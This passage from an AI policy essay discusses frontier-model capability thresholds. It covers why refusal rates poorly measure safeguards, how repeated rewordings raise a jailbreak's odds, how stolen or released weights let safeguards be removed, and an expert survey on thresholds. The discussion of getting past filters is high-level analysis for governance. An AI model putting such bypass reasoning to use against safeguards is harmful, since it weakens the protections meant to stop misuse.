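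The refusal rate can also mislead as a measure of safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests. An attacker who tries ten different wordings has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, if each attempt is independent. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the account after the third, but a refusal target alone is a poor guide to how well the safeguards would stop a persistent attacker. A better target would be the time or money a skilled team needs to get past all the protections together.

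Filters and account bans also stop working if somebody steals the model or the developer releases its parameters for anyone to download, because users can then remove the safeguards. The target therefore has to cover theft as well, and a model past the trigger may not be suitable for open release.

Finally, there may be no safeguards that meet the target. If Anthropic is right that full resistance to jailbreaks isn't possible, a law requiring it would in effect ban every model past the trigger. A government might want that for the most dangerous capabilities, but it should then call the rule a limit and accept the much higher standard of evidence that a ban needs. Otherwise, companies will find out what the rule means only when they have a finished model that can't comply.

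### What experts thought in 2024

Researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD surveyed experts about many of these choices (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 responded. The participants rated 98 statements in September and October 2024, though not everyone answered every question.

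Participants generally agreed that there should be different types of thresholds for different purposes, such as deciding whether a model needs more scrutiny, needs more safeguards or should be released. They also generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. They didn't want either companies or governments to set the thresholds alone. They disagreed about the role of training compute, but widely agreed that it shouldn't be used by itself to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

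Most experts thought a company should tell the public and important stakeholders when a model crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else the company should do. The first version of the FRONTIER Act had the same gap between reporting a problem and stopping the model.

The survey probably makes thresholds look more popular than they are. It included no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have implied that they are. It also defined a threshold as a point beyond which more safeguards are necessary, which is closer to a limit than to a trigger for scrutiny. The experts answered before any company had added safeguards because it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, and before any government had taken a frontier model offline, so some may have changed their minds since.
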